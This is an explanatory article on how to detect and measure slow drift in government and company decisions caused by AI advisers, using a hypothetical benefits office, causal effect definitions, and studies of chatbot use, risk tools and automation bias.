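# Detecting slow drift in institutional decisions caused by AI advisers

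## Where AI advice enters government and company decisions

An AI adviser is a system that gives a score, recommendation, summary or draft to a person, who then makes the decision. Lenders use such systems to assess loan applicants, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will turn up for trial, and civil servants use chatbots to prepare briefings. A person usually has the final say, so it is clear who is responsible for the decision. That alone doesn't show how much the adviser influenced the decision, or whether its influence is growing.

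Drift is any gradual change in an institution's decisions, whatever its cause. Decisions can drift because different cases arrive, legislators amend the law, experienced staff retire, or a new manager prefers a stricter line. An AI adviser that leans slightly in one direction can produce the same change, and the yearly figures would look no different. The difficulty is finding out how much of the drift the adviser caused.

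An imaginary benefits office decides 1,000 claims a month and approves 60% of them. It then installs an AI adviser that raises the approval rate by 0.1 percentage point each month, so the office approves one more claim than before in the first month, two more in the second, and so on. Nobody would notice one extra approval in a thousand claims. After five years, though, the office approves 66% of claims, which is 60 more every month than it would have approved at its old rate.

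### Four arrangements, and the chatbot beside them

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, sorts decision-making into four arrangements, running from no reliance on an algorithm to complete reliance. (An algorithm here is any fixed procedure, from a points table to a machine-learning model, that turns facts about a case into an output.) In the benefits office they would look like this:

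| Arrangement | What the benefits officer receives | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | The claim file | The officer |
| Prediction only | The file, and an estimate: a 30% chance that the claimant is ineligible | The officer |
| Prediction plus recommendation | The file, the same estimate, and the advice "approve" | The officer |
| Algorithm decides | Nothing; a rule approves every claim below a set level of risk | The rule |

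Albright's main point is that predictions and recommendations are different things, though people tend to confuse them. The 30% estimate is a claim about the world, and later facts can show whether such estimates are accurate. The advice to approve also depends on a judgement about how much risk the office should accept. If managers raised the cut-off from 20% to 40%, the advice for this claimant would change from "refuse" to "approve", but the estimates would stay the same. An adviser can therefore start pushing decisions in a new direction while its predictions stay just as accurate, and an audit that checks only accuracy would miss the change. The distinction matters in practice, since bail judges in Kentucky became more lenient when recommendations were added to the risk scores they already had.

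Lending is a familiar company example. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a process in which an algorithm may predict how likely an applicant is to default, the firm may recommend refusing applicants below some threshold, and employees often make the final decision. McKay notes that this combination of prediction and recommendation happens every day.

Albright's scheme fits decisions in which somebody has already framed the question, such as whether to grant bail or make a loan. Chatbots built on large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text, which write text in reply to a request) often come in earlier, when an official asks for a summary of a policy area, a list of options, or a first draft of a letter. The reply may contain no prediction or recommendation, but it still includes some facts and omits others, and it may present one view as the consensus and another as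 fringe. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a study of government chatbot use in Germany, Switzerland and the UK, concentrates on these tasks because they affect how an official understands a topic in the first place.

Suppose a chatbot in the benefits office condenses a 40-page medical file to one page and leaves out the claimant's failed attempt to go back to work. The officer reads the page carefully, applies the law correctly and refuses the claim. With a risk tool, an auditor can at least count how often decisions matched the advice, but this chatbot made no recommendation to compare with the decision, so its influence is harder to measure.

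AI advice differs from earlier hidden influence on officials because a great many officials can share one adviser. If fifty officials put similar questions to the same chatbot, they may all receive the same slant, and AlgorithmWatch warns that the resulting agreement can be mistaken for an independent consensus. Human assistants also leave things out of summaries, and AlgorithmWatch acknowledges that hidden influence on officials is older than computers, but the blind spots of fifty different assistants will partly cancel out.

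### Examples from 2025 and 2026

Government developers in the UK built Redbox, a chatbot for civil servants that ran on commercial language models and could summarise documents and recast information as a Cabinet note. AlgorithmWatch puts its use in summer 2025 at over 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become freely available to many departments. The Cabinet Office turned to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice made a deal with OpenAI to give 2,500 civil servants ChatGPT.

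Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, told *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with a chatbot, mostly Anthropic's Claude, to structure his thoughts. According to AlgorithmWatch's account of the interview, he gives it loose ideas, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks about the answer and repeats the process, usually four or five times. When asked for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his official role. The sessions he describes don't produce decisions, but he makes later decisions with those ideas in mind.

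Traces of chatbot use also appear in parliamentary documents. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a program to tell human writing from chatbot writing and ran it on written statements from the UK Parliament and motions from the Swedish one. In the UK, the share of texts with at least one flagged paragraph rose from 2.4% in 2021 to 15% in the first four months of 2026. In Sweden it rose from 1.0% in the 2021–22 session to 9.4% in 2025–26. The starting figures are false alarms, since hardly anyone in a parliament was using language models then. The UK false-alarm rate may not be perfectly steady, as it had already reached 3.5% in 2022, when ChatGPT was available only at the end of the year, but that is still far below 15%. Classifying each text as a whole produced almost no false alarms and gave lower figures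 for the latest period, 2.1% in the UK and 6.5% in Sweden. The upward trend in chatbot-written text is hard to doubt, but it doesn't show that chatbots influenced decisions, since a minister can have a chatbot write up a decision that she reached entirely by herself.

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft federal regulations with Gemini. At a presentation the month before, more than 100 staff had heard that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. According to the version of the story republished by Undark (2026), the department aimed to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, with the first draft taking no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told a meeting. These are goals, and it is not yet clear how much of an AI draft will survive into a final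 rule. But a draft already contains choices about what to cover and whom to exempt, and hurried reviewers will probably leave most of those choices alone.

Other agencies are using AI at other stages. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, a 2026 article in a Harvard law journal, mentions tools that sort public comments on proposed rules, and a Treasury tool that picks out existing regulations to rescind. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports increasing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

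On 27 August 2026 Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM, the US government's human resources agency), told federal agencies to adopt AI throughout the hiring process. Kupor's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) discusses uses including drafting job notices, screening résumés and summarising candidates. A week later CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* (2026) described a plan to test AI interviews on applicants to Tech Force, which recruits technologists from the private sector for two-year government posts.

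US policy requires extra safeguards when an AI output is a "principal basis" for a significant decision. Kupor's memo accepts that this can include decisions a human formally approves, if officials merely ratify what the AI produced. The safeguards generally do not apply when an official independently reviews the underlying record and reaches her own conclusion. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) lists them as testing before use, an assessment of likely impacts, and monitoring for harm. In that article, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can weigh heavily on an outcome and still escape all of these requirements. The objection seems right for slow change. An official can review every file conscientiously and still be influenced each time by the AI summary she read first. Monitoring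 might reveal that influence, but under the memo her careful review is a reason not to require it.

### Why slow change is hard to see

An adviser with a slight lean tips borderline cases, where a reasonable officer could have decided either way, but will not get a hopeless claim approved. Each decision therefore looks defensible on its own, and a reviewer who pulls the file will find sensible reasons for it. She could read a hundred such files without finding a mistake, because there may be none. The lean changes the proportion of borderline cases decided each way.

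Some errors also go undetected. McKay points out that a lender learns about a bad loan when the borrower defaults, but never learns that a rejected applicant would have repaid. A lending adviser that drifted towards refusal would therefore produce few visible failures, and might even seem to be improving. A benefits office is somewhat better able to detect wrongful refusals because claimants can appeal, though many with a good case never do.

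Government Executive's *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (2026) notes that the federal government lost thousands of workers in 2025. When people leave, the office loses their memory of how it used to treat doubtful claims, and their replacements may have worked with an AI adviser from their first day. The advisers are replaced even faster than the staff. A department that went from Redbox to Gemini has had two advisers in quick succession, each with different tendencies, so a change in its decisions might come from either adviser or from the switch.

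Eventually staff forget how they made decisions before the tool. Managers write new training material around it, and last year's approval rate becomes the standard for judging this year's. In the benefits office, a supervisor who compares each year with the one before sees a rise of 1.2 percentage points every time, which she can easily attribute to the economy. To see the total change, she would have to compare the current rate with the early rate of 60%, and by then she would also have to check whether the claims were still of the same kind.

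### Counterfactuals, random assignment, standard errors and percentage points

Most methods for detecting an adviser's influence rest on a few statistical ideas. The most basic is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if one thing had been different. An adviser's influence on a claim is the difference between the decision the officer made with its advice and the decision she would have made without it, only one of which ever takes place.

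A decision's resemblance to a chatbot's answer does not prove that a chatbot influenced it. In April 2025 the US government announced tariffs that observers traced to a simple formula, and AlgorithmWatch recounts that several chatbots offered the same formula when people asked them how to fix trade deficits. An official may have asked a chatbot, or may have thought of the formula unaided, since it is the kind of crude answer that people also come up with. AlgorithmWatch calls the case unprovable. Kupor's memo runs into the same difficulty. For several uses of AI, it expects officials to justify a decision in a way that ensures they would reach the same result from the source documents themselves, but a signature cannot establish what an official would have decided without AI.

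Random assignment gets around the problem for groups of cases, though never for a single one. Suppose the office tosses a coin for each new claim and shows the officer the advice only if it lands heads. The result doesn't depend on the strength of the claim, the officer on duty or the law at the time, so over many claims the two groups should be alike in all these respects, apart from chance differences. If officers approve 63% of the claims with advice and 60% of those without, the gap of three percentage points is an estimate of the advice's average influence. Comparing officers who like the tool with officers who avoid it would give much weaker evidence, because they may have differed from the start.

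The estimate still varies by chance, depending on which cases happen to turn up. Its standard error is the typical distance between the measured figure and the true one. For an approval rate $p$ over $n$ independent claims, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With $p = 0.6$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is about 0.0155, or roughly 1.5 percentage points. A measured figure lies within two standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time, so an office with a steady 60% rate would usually record between 57% and 63% in a month. The adviser shifts the rate by 0.1 point a month, about one-fifteenth of the standard error. Pooling claims over a longer period reduces the error, but halving it takes four times as many claims. With a full year of 12,000 claims, it is still about 0.45 points.

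Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. If approvals go from 60% to 66%, they rise by 6 percentage points, or by 10 percent, because 6 is a tenth of 60. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds much more alarming.

By the end of the fifth year, a single month's figures would probably be enough to detect the office's drift, since the rise from 60% to 66% is about four times the monthly standard error. But the standard error accounts only for random variation. If a recession had sent the office needier claimants, the same rise would be just as detectable, even though the adviser hadn't caused it.

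## What counts as drift caused by an adviser

To work out how much of a rise in approvals the adviser caused, the benefits office would have to know how many of this year's claims it would have approved without the adviser. It can't get that number from the old 60% approval rate, because that rate comes from different claims.

### Two possible decisions on the same claim

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, define three "potential decisions" for each case: the decision a person would make if the algorithm recommended yes, if it recommended no, and if it made no recommendation. A benefits officer who would approve a claim in all three situations ignores the adviser. If she would follow the recommendation whichever way it went, she complies. She could also defy the adviser by always doing the opposite, or abandon her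 own view whenever she received any recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that these last two responses don't occur, because people have little reason to behave that way unless the tool is bad.

An adviser's influence on a claim is the decision the officer makes with it minus the decision she would have made without it, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. The influence is +1 if the adviser turns a refusal into an approval, −1 if it turns an approval into a refusal, and 0 if she would have decided the same way regardless. The average over all claims is the adviser's influence on the approval rate. This average can be small even when the adviser changes many decisions, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. For example, an adviser that turned 50 refusals into approvals and 50 approvals into refusals each month would leave the rate at 60%, even though 100 claimants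 had received a different answer.

"Without it" can also mean either that the adviser gives no recommendation in a particular case or that there is no adviser at all. McLaughlin and Spiess note that decisions may differ between these two situations. Suppose the officer normally sees a recommendation and today the field is blank. She might take the blank as a sign that the claim is difficult and spend longer on it. She has also seen thousands of the adviser's recommendations, so she has a good idea of what it would have recommended. An officer whose employer never bought the system lacks that knowledge. The unexposed baseline is the decisions of people who have never used the adviser, and the adviser's full influence is how far decisions differ from that baseline.

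Drift also requires the adviser's influence to grow or shrink gradually. If an adviser raised the approval rate by three percentage points on its first day and its effect stayed the same size afterward, it would have considerable influence, but it would have caused a single jump rather than drift.

### Agreement is not influence

Many offices can easily calculate an agreement rate, the share of decisions that match the adviser's recommendation. It is tempting to treat this as a measure of influence. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, describe a simple model that shows why it isn't one. In their model a judge has a default decision for each case, which she would make with no tool. If the tool recommends the same thing, she does it. If the tool recommends something else, she switches to its recommendation with a certain probability,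 which Raji and Liu call her responsiveness. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which her default already matches the recommendation, and $J$ her responsiveness, which for simplicity is the same in every case. Then

$$\text{agreement rate} = a + (1-a)J.$$

The adviser changes only the $(1-a)J$ part of the agreement rate. For example, officers in a hypothetical benefits office would match 90% of the recommendations without seeing them, and give way on a fifth of the rest. The office's agreement rate is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.2, or 92%, and the adviser changes 2% of decisions. In a second office, officers would match only 60% without seeing them, but give way on four-fifths of the rest. The agreement rate there is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.8, also 92%, although the adviser changes 32% of decisions, so the two offices can't be distinguished by their agreement rates alone.

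In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) name the kinds of decisions that the agreement rate mixes together. A decision is "always aligned" if it would match the recommendation whether or not the person saw it, and "yielding" if it would match only if the person saw it. A decision is "never aligned" if it would differ from the recommendation either way, and "contrarian" if it would differ only if the person saw the recommendation. Of the 92 matching decisions per hundred, 90 are always aligned in the office with little influence, and 60 in the other.

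Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental studies of reliance on AI and warn that agreement with an AI doesn't show how its advice affected people's behaviour. Twenty of the studies had people decide in stages, which lets researchers compare decisions before and after the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses that method where the data allow it, counting only cases in which the person initially disagreed with the AI. Where people gave no initial decision, it compares them with a control group that had no AI. If 40% of the control group decide differently from the AI's recommendation, and only 30% of the advised group do, the advice has reduced disagreement by 10 of a possible 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 25%.

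These corrections work well for a short experiment with people who are new to the adviser, but less well for an officer who has used it for five years. Her "initial" decision may already reflect what she has learned from the adviser, and comparing it with her final decision would miss that influence.

### Four quantities, and the benefits office in year five

Wang and Baiocchi deal with this by defining four effects, each of which compares people with different histories of using an algorithm. Their definitions concern outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, because they want to know whether assistance helps. The versions below concern decisions instead, so a positive number means more approvals, whether or not those approvals are correct.

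Let $P_t(h, z)$ be the office's approval rate at time $t$. The letter $h$ stands for history: 1 if the officers have had the adviser for every earlier claim, 0 if they have never had it. The letter $z$ is 1 if they see advice on the present claim and 0 if they don't. The four quantities are:

- The total effect, $P_t(1,1) - P_t(0,0)$, compares officers who have always had the adviser with officers who have never had it.
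- The immediate effect, $P_t(0,1) - P_t(0,0)$, is what happens when people see the advice for the very first time at $t$. Neither group has any earlier exposure.
- The habituation effect, $P_t(1,1) - P_t(0,1)$, compares long-standing users with first-time users when both can see the advice.
- The carry-over effect, $P_t(1,0) - P_t(0,0)$, compares long-standing users who have just lost the advice with people who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi call this the skilling effect, because they use it to ask whether people's own abilities have improved or decayed.

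Adding the immediate effect to the habituation effect gives the total effect, because $P_t(0,1)$ appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign and cancels out:

$$[P_t(0,1) - P_t(0,0)] + [P_t(1,1) - P_t(0,1)] = P_t(1,1) - P_t(0,0).$$

In the imaginary benefits office, the adviser's addition to the approval rate climbs from 4.9 points to 6.0 during the fifth year, and its average is 5.45. Suppose that the unexposed baseline has stayed at 60%, and that 4 of the 5.45 points persist when the adviser is hidden, because officers have absorbed its more lenient standard. Suppose also that an equally experienced officer who had never used the adviser would approve only 0.45 points more on first seeing its advice. The year's approval rates would then be:

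| Earlier claims | Present claim | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the adviser | No advice | 60.00% |
| Never had the adviser | Advice | 60.45% |
| Always had the adviser | No advice | 64.00% |
| Always had the adviser | Advice | 65.45% |

The total effect is 5.45 points, made up of an immediate effect of 0.45 and a habituation effect of 5. The carry-over effect is 4.

Suppose a manager wants to measure the adviser's influence and hides its advice on a random selection of claims. All the officers are long-standing users, so she compares 65.45% on claims with advice to 64% on claims without it, a difference of 1.45 points. Her random selection is fair, but she has missed nearly three-quarters of the total effect. The other 4 points come from changes in how the officers decide after long use of the adviser, which also affect the claims without advice. To measure those points, she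 would need people who had never used the adviser, and there are none in an office that gave it to everybody on the same day.

The habituation effect already includes all of the carry-over effect, so the carry-over effect is not a third part of the total. In this office, the habituation effect has two sources. The officers have become more lenient even without advice (4 points), and they respond more strongly when advice appears, by 1.45 points instead of the 0.45 of a first-time user (1 further point). The second source is plausible. In one of Raji and Liu's models, for instance, a judge starts to follow a tool only after she has seen it in a large enough share of her cases.

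The same quantities can describe change since the start. In the first month nobody has any earlier exposure, so the habituation effect is zero and the total effect equals the immediate effect. As Wang and Baiocchi show, it follows that

$$\text{total}_t - \text{total}_1 = (\text{immediate}_t - \text{immediate}_1) + \text{habituation}_t.$$

The office's total effect grew by 5.35 points, from 0.1 in its first month to an average of 5.45 in year five. Habituation accounts for 5 points of that growth. The other 0.35 comes from a larger immediate effect, meaning that a first-time user would now react more strongly than a first-time user did at the beginning. On Wang and Baiocchi's assumptions, that can happen only if something besides exposure has changed, such as the people applying, the staff's general experience or the resources available. For example, if more claims are now borderline, the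 advice can change the decision on more of them.

Few experiments have tried to measure any of this. Wang and Baiocchi used an AI research tool and one human reviewer to survey trials published between January 2023 and June 2026 in which people made repeated decisions with an algorithm's help. Only 51 of 274 trials examined whether the algorithm's effect changed with exposure or outlasted the assistance. In the median trial, each person made 28 decisions, which a benefits officer might get through in a few days.

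### Other reasons for decisions to change

The total effect always compares two groups at the same date. Comparing the office with its own past brings in everything else that has happened since. If $P_0$ is the approval rate before the adviser arrived, the change since then is

$$P_t(1,1) - P_0 = [P_t(0,0) - P_0] + \text{total}_t.$$

The term in brackets is the drift that would have occurred with no adviser. In the example above, it was zero. If a recession had instead raised the unexposed baseline from 60% to 63%, and the recorded figure were still 65.45%, the recession would have caused 3 points of the rise and the adviser 2.45.

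A change in the case mix can therefore affect the result in two ways. Needier claimants raise the approval rate in any office, with or without an adviser. More borderline claimants may leave the baseline unchanged but give the adviser more decisions to influence. The resulting growth in the adviser's influence requires both the new claimants and the adviser, so dividing it between them would be arbitrary. It belongs to the total effect, but it isn't habituation.

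Experience is easy to confuse with habituation, because both build up with every claim an officer decides. An officer with five years' experience may approve more claims only because she has learned to recognise the conditions that qualify. The unexposed officers in the table therefore had to be as experienced as the exposed ones. If we compared a veteran who uses the adviser with a new recruit who has never used it, we would mistake what the veteran has learned about the job for an effect of the software.

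The effects of a new policy can be hard to separate from those of the adviser, even when it is easy to establish when the policy began. Suppose ministers ask for a more generous approach, and managers respond by changing the cut-off at which the adviser recommends approval. The officers notice only that the recommendations have changed. By the definition above, the resulting approvals count as the adviser's influence, which seems right because they would not have happened without it. But the managers chose the new direction, so an investigator who reported only that "the AI has made the office more lenient" would mislead people.

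The adviser may also change because its supplier updates it. Wang and Baiocchi assume a fixed algorithm. They acknowledge that large language models break this assumption, because a model's replies depend on the user's prompts and can change as it accumulates information about the user. If the model changes, the immediate effect in year five comes from a different adviser than the one introduced in year one. Habituation also becomes harder to define, because officers may have grown used to a version that no longer exists. The sum of the two effects is still correct, but a supplier's update could now be part of the reason for a larger immediate effect.

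Political scientists use the term "policy drift" in yet another sense. In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker (2020) apply it to rules that stay the same while changes in the world around them alter their effects. A standard example is a minimum wage that loses value because nobody adjusts it for inflation. They distinguish drift from conversion, where officials reinterpret existing rules for a new purpose, and from layering, where a new policy added to an old one changes how the old one works.

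The history of US disability insurance shows how far benefit decisions can move without an AI adviser. The share of the workforce receiving these benefits grew from 0.18% in 1957 to 4.7% in 2016. Women entered the labour force in large numbers, jobs for less educated men disappeared, and the workforce aged. Sympathetic officials read the eligibility rules more broadly. A 1984 law then made it harder to end people's benefits and led the agency to assess whether applicants could realistically work, instead of relying on objective medical tests. If the agency had also installed an AI adviser in 1984, the adviser would have appeared to have a large effect on the caseload.

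Policy drift can involve an algorithm. Gualdi and Ong (2025), in *AI drifting and converting emergency policies*, studied SISFOH, a Peruvian system that classified households as not poor, poor or very poor using information such as salaries, vehicles and electricity consumption. During the pandemic, the government used these classifications to select households for an emergency payment of 380 soles (about $110). Lockdowns had deprived many people of their income, but the system still classified them as not poor. Gualdi and Ong argue that SISFOH itself contributed to the policy drift, because the welfare administration depended on it so heavily that officials resisted changing the rules. They base this on interviews with six policymakers. The interviews are good evidence of how these policymakers saw their options, but they can't show what the policymakers would have done with a different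 system.

An investigator has to choose an alternative to compare the system with before she can say in which direction it shifted decisions. A former minister told Gualdi and Ong that without SISFOH there could have been no emergency policy at all. If the alternative was paying nobody, SISFOH gave money to many households, but it excluded people if the alternative was paying everybody, which is close to what the government ended up doing.

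### "Agreement is rising, so the adviser must be causing it"

A manager who suspects that an adviser is changing her office's decisions may reason like this:

1. The staff agree with the adviser more and more often.
2. Nothing else has changed.
3. So the adviser is causing the decisions to drift.

This argument has a gap even in simple cases, because rising agreement does not establish that the decisions have drifted. If the officers approve 60% of claims and the adviser recommends approving 60%, their agreement rate could be anything from 20% to 100%, depending on how many of the same claims they choose. It could rise for years while the approval rate stayed the same. Conversely, if the adviser becomes slightly more lenient every month and the officers keep following it 90% of the time, its influence grows while the agreement rate stays flat.

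An adviser and its users can agree more often because the adviser has learned to imitate them. Suppose the supplier retrains the adviser every year on the office's decisions. Its recommendations move closer to what the officers would have decided anyway, and agreement rises from 80% to 95% even though no officer has changed her mind. The agreement rate measures how often the staff and the adviser match, so we can't tell from it which of them changed.

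In 2012, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced a risk tool that recommended whether to detain or release people. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, examined 1.4 million of these cases from 2012 to 2016, when the agency went through 19 versions of the tool. Policymakers repeatedly added, removed and reweighted risk factors to reduce dissents from officers and supervisors. According to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, a government review found that officers overrode nearly 22% of the tool's decisions in its first year, and that changes to the algorithm in 2014 cut this to 7.6%. The government had been adjusting the tool to suit the officers, but someone who saw only those two percentages might conclude that the officers were deferring to it.

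The edits may not explain the whole fall. Koulish and Calvo found that dissent also changed while the tool stayed the same. Under a single version, it fell from 30% to a little over 15% in the year after the 2012 election, which they think may reflect officers and the algorithm adjusting to each other. As the 2016 election approached, it rose from about 4% to almost 14%. They link that rise to the officers' political preferences, noting that the officers' union had endorsed Donald Trump. So the second premise can fail when the staff's attitudes change, even if the adviser and the law stay the same.

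An adviser that imitates its users may also influence decisions without causing drift. Suppose it has learned the office's old habits, and a recession would have led unadvised officers to raise the approval rate from 60% to 63%. If its advice keeps the rate at 60%, its influence is −3 points, but someone looking only for changes in the rate would miss it.

Officers can come to agree more often with an accurate adviser even if they never consult it. Suppose the adviser is right on 95% of claims and the officers, working alone, are right on 80%. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, that happens 77% of the time (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20). If better medical records then raise the officers' own accuracy to 90%, the same calculation gives 86%, a rise of nine points.

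If the officers had instead improved because the adviser kept showing them what they had overlooked, the adviser would have caused any resulting drift, however welcome. Drift here includes improvements, although the word suggests that something has gone wrong. If the definition covered only bad changes, an investigator would have to settle what the right decisions were before she could measure anything, and in borderline claims that is often the hardest part. It is better to measure the influence first and ask separately whether it is a fault.

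Some advisers list options without recommending any. Suppose a chatbot lists possible next steps for an officer and regularly leaves out "ask for a second medical examination". She has no recommendation to agree or disagree with, so there is no agreement rate to measure. An office could count how often she picks something from the list, but that figure would probably be near 100% from the first day. The adviser's influence is still easy to define as the difference between her decision with this list and her decision without it.

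The ICE tool is a close real example. Until 2017 it could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. After a change that year it never recommended release, although officers could still order it. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* found that releases fell by about half, from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. Officers kept following the tool's detention recommendations almost as often as before, so the agreement rate for those recommendations would have shown little sign of the fall in releases.

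An argument that holds in all three cases would compare officers who use the adviser with equally experienced officers who have never used it, on the same kinds of claims at the same date, without relying on the agreement rate. It would need to show that the two groups decide differently and that the gap between them has widened over the years. If both are true, the adviser's growing influence accounts for the widening, even if a supplier or a manager set the direction. The comparison group disappears when everyone gets the tool, so an office that wants this evidence in year five has to keep some officers, ideally chosen at random, away from the adviser from the start and limit how much they pick up from colleagues who use it.

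## Over-reliance and the weight people give to advice

Few offices keep a group of officers who have never used the adviser, but an experimenter can quickly create a comparison group by giving advice to some volunteers and not to others. Psychologists, doctors and economists have run many experiments on advice, which are good evidence of how people respond to it. Most lasted a single session, so they are much weaker evidence of how an institution's decisions change over years.

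### Acting on wrong advice, and missing what the system missed

Automation bias means following automated advice, or doing nothing because the system gave none, when the available evidence should have led to another decision. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early experiment with pilots. During a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, although their instruments contradicted the recommendation. A quarter of pilots made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

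Researchers call it an error of commission when a person acts on wrong advice. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system gave no warning. For example, a pilot may not notice the plane slowly leaving its planned altitude because no alarm sounds, even though the altimeter shows the change. A benefits officer would commit an error of commission if she approved a claim on the adviser's recommendation despite a payslip in the file showing that the claimant earns too much. She would commit an error of omission if she overlooked a missing medical report because the adviser, which normally flags such gaps, failed to flag it.

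Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish weak automation bias from strong. In the weak form, which they regard as a kind of negligence, the officer never looks at the payslip. In the strong form, which they regard as misplaced deference, she reads it and approves the claim anyway because she gives the adviser more authority than the evidence. The two probably need different remedies, since requiring officers to open every document would help with the first but do little about the second. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count it as automation bias when an unreasonable workload left the officer no time to check.

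Errors of commission and omission both require evidence against the advice, which the file on a borderline claim may not contain. The adviser could therefore produce the benefits office's entire six-point rise in approvals without a single error of either kind. The research is still useful, because people who follow advice despite good reason not to will presumably follow it at least as readily when they have no such reason.

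### Three Dutch experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. Participants played board members of a Dutch high school who had to choose which of three new teachers to let go. They saw each teacher's short written evaluation from the personnel department and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance, supposedly with 95% accuracy. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so the two always conflicted. A random half of the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had.

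| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most people overruled the score and let the teacher with the worst written evaluation go. In the first two experiments, the small differences between the algorithm and the consultants could easily be due to chance. The civil servants were clearly less willing to follow the algorithm.

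The second experiment also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname, El Amrani, instead of a Dutch one. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% of those who saw the Moroccan surname let her go, compared with 8.6% of those who saw a Dutch one. If the name made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would appear about 8% of the time. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had planned to count only gaps in the expected direction, which halves that figure to 4%. This evidence is suggestive at best, and most of it comes from the consultants' scores. The figures were 12.9% and 6.2% with the consultants' scores, and 11.6% and 10.6% with the algorithm's. Because the difference between the two sources could be chance, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective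 adherence occurs with both kinds of advice, though the algorithm figures alone are weak evidence for it.

In the third experiment the pattern reversed. Among 1,203 civil servants of Dutch descent, 5.0% let go the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.3% let go the teacher with the Dutch name. A few weeks earlier, the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had relied on an algorithm that used nationality to help select applicants for closer checks, and officials had wrongly accused many families of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination and to bad algorithms. Consistent with this, the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms showed no clear distrust of them (6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the consultants). But the civil servants belonged to a panel linked to the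 government, and some may have wanted to appear unprejudiced.

None of the three experiments included a group without a score, so they can compare an algorithm with a consultant but can't measure how much either one changed decisions. The results could look the same whether both had a large influence or neither had any.

Selective adherence could turn balanced advice into lopsided institutional decisions. Suppose the benefits office's adviser makes 100 mistaken recommendations a month, 50 to approve and 50 to refuse. If officers follow 20% of the mistaken approvals and 30% of the mistaken refusals, they wrongly approve 10 claims and wrongly refuse 15. The approval rate falls by half a percentage point, but an auditor who examined only the recommendations would find no bias toward approval or refusal.

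### Doctors with faulty advice

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. The most common measure of automation bias was how often people agreed with wrong recommendations. The results were mixed, and some studies found no automation bias. Professional experience usually gave some protection, but experts were still vulnerable. Explanations often made an AI system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate.

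Making people do more of the work was more promising. In one experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, participants had to ask for the advice, wait for it, or make their own decision first. They relied less on wrong recommendations, but they liked these versions of the system less. Romeo and Conti found their studies by searching for terms such as "automation bias" and "over-reliance", so their review is a better guide to what affects over-reliance than to how common it is.

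*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The product did not exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. On mammograms with a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review warns against applying these figures directly to hospitals.

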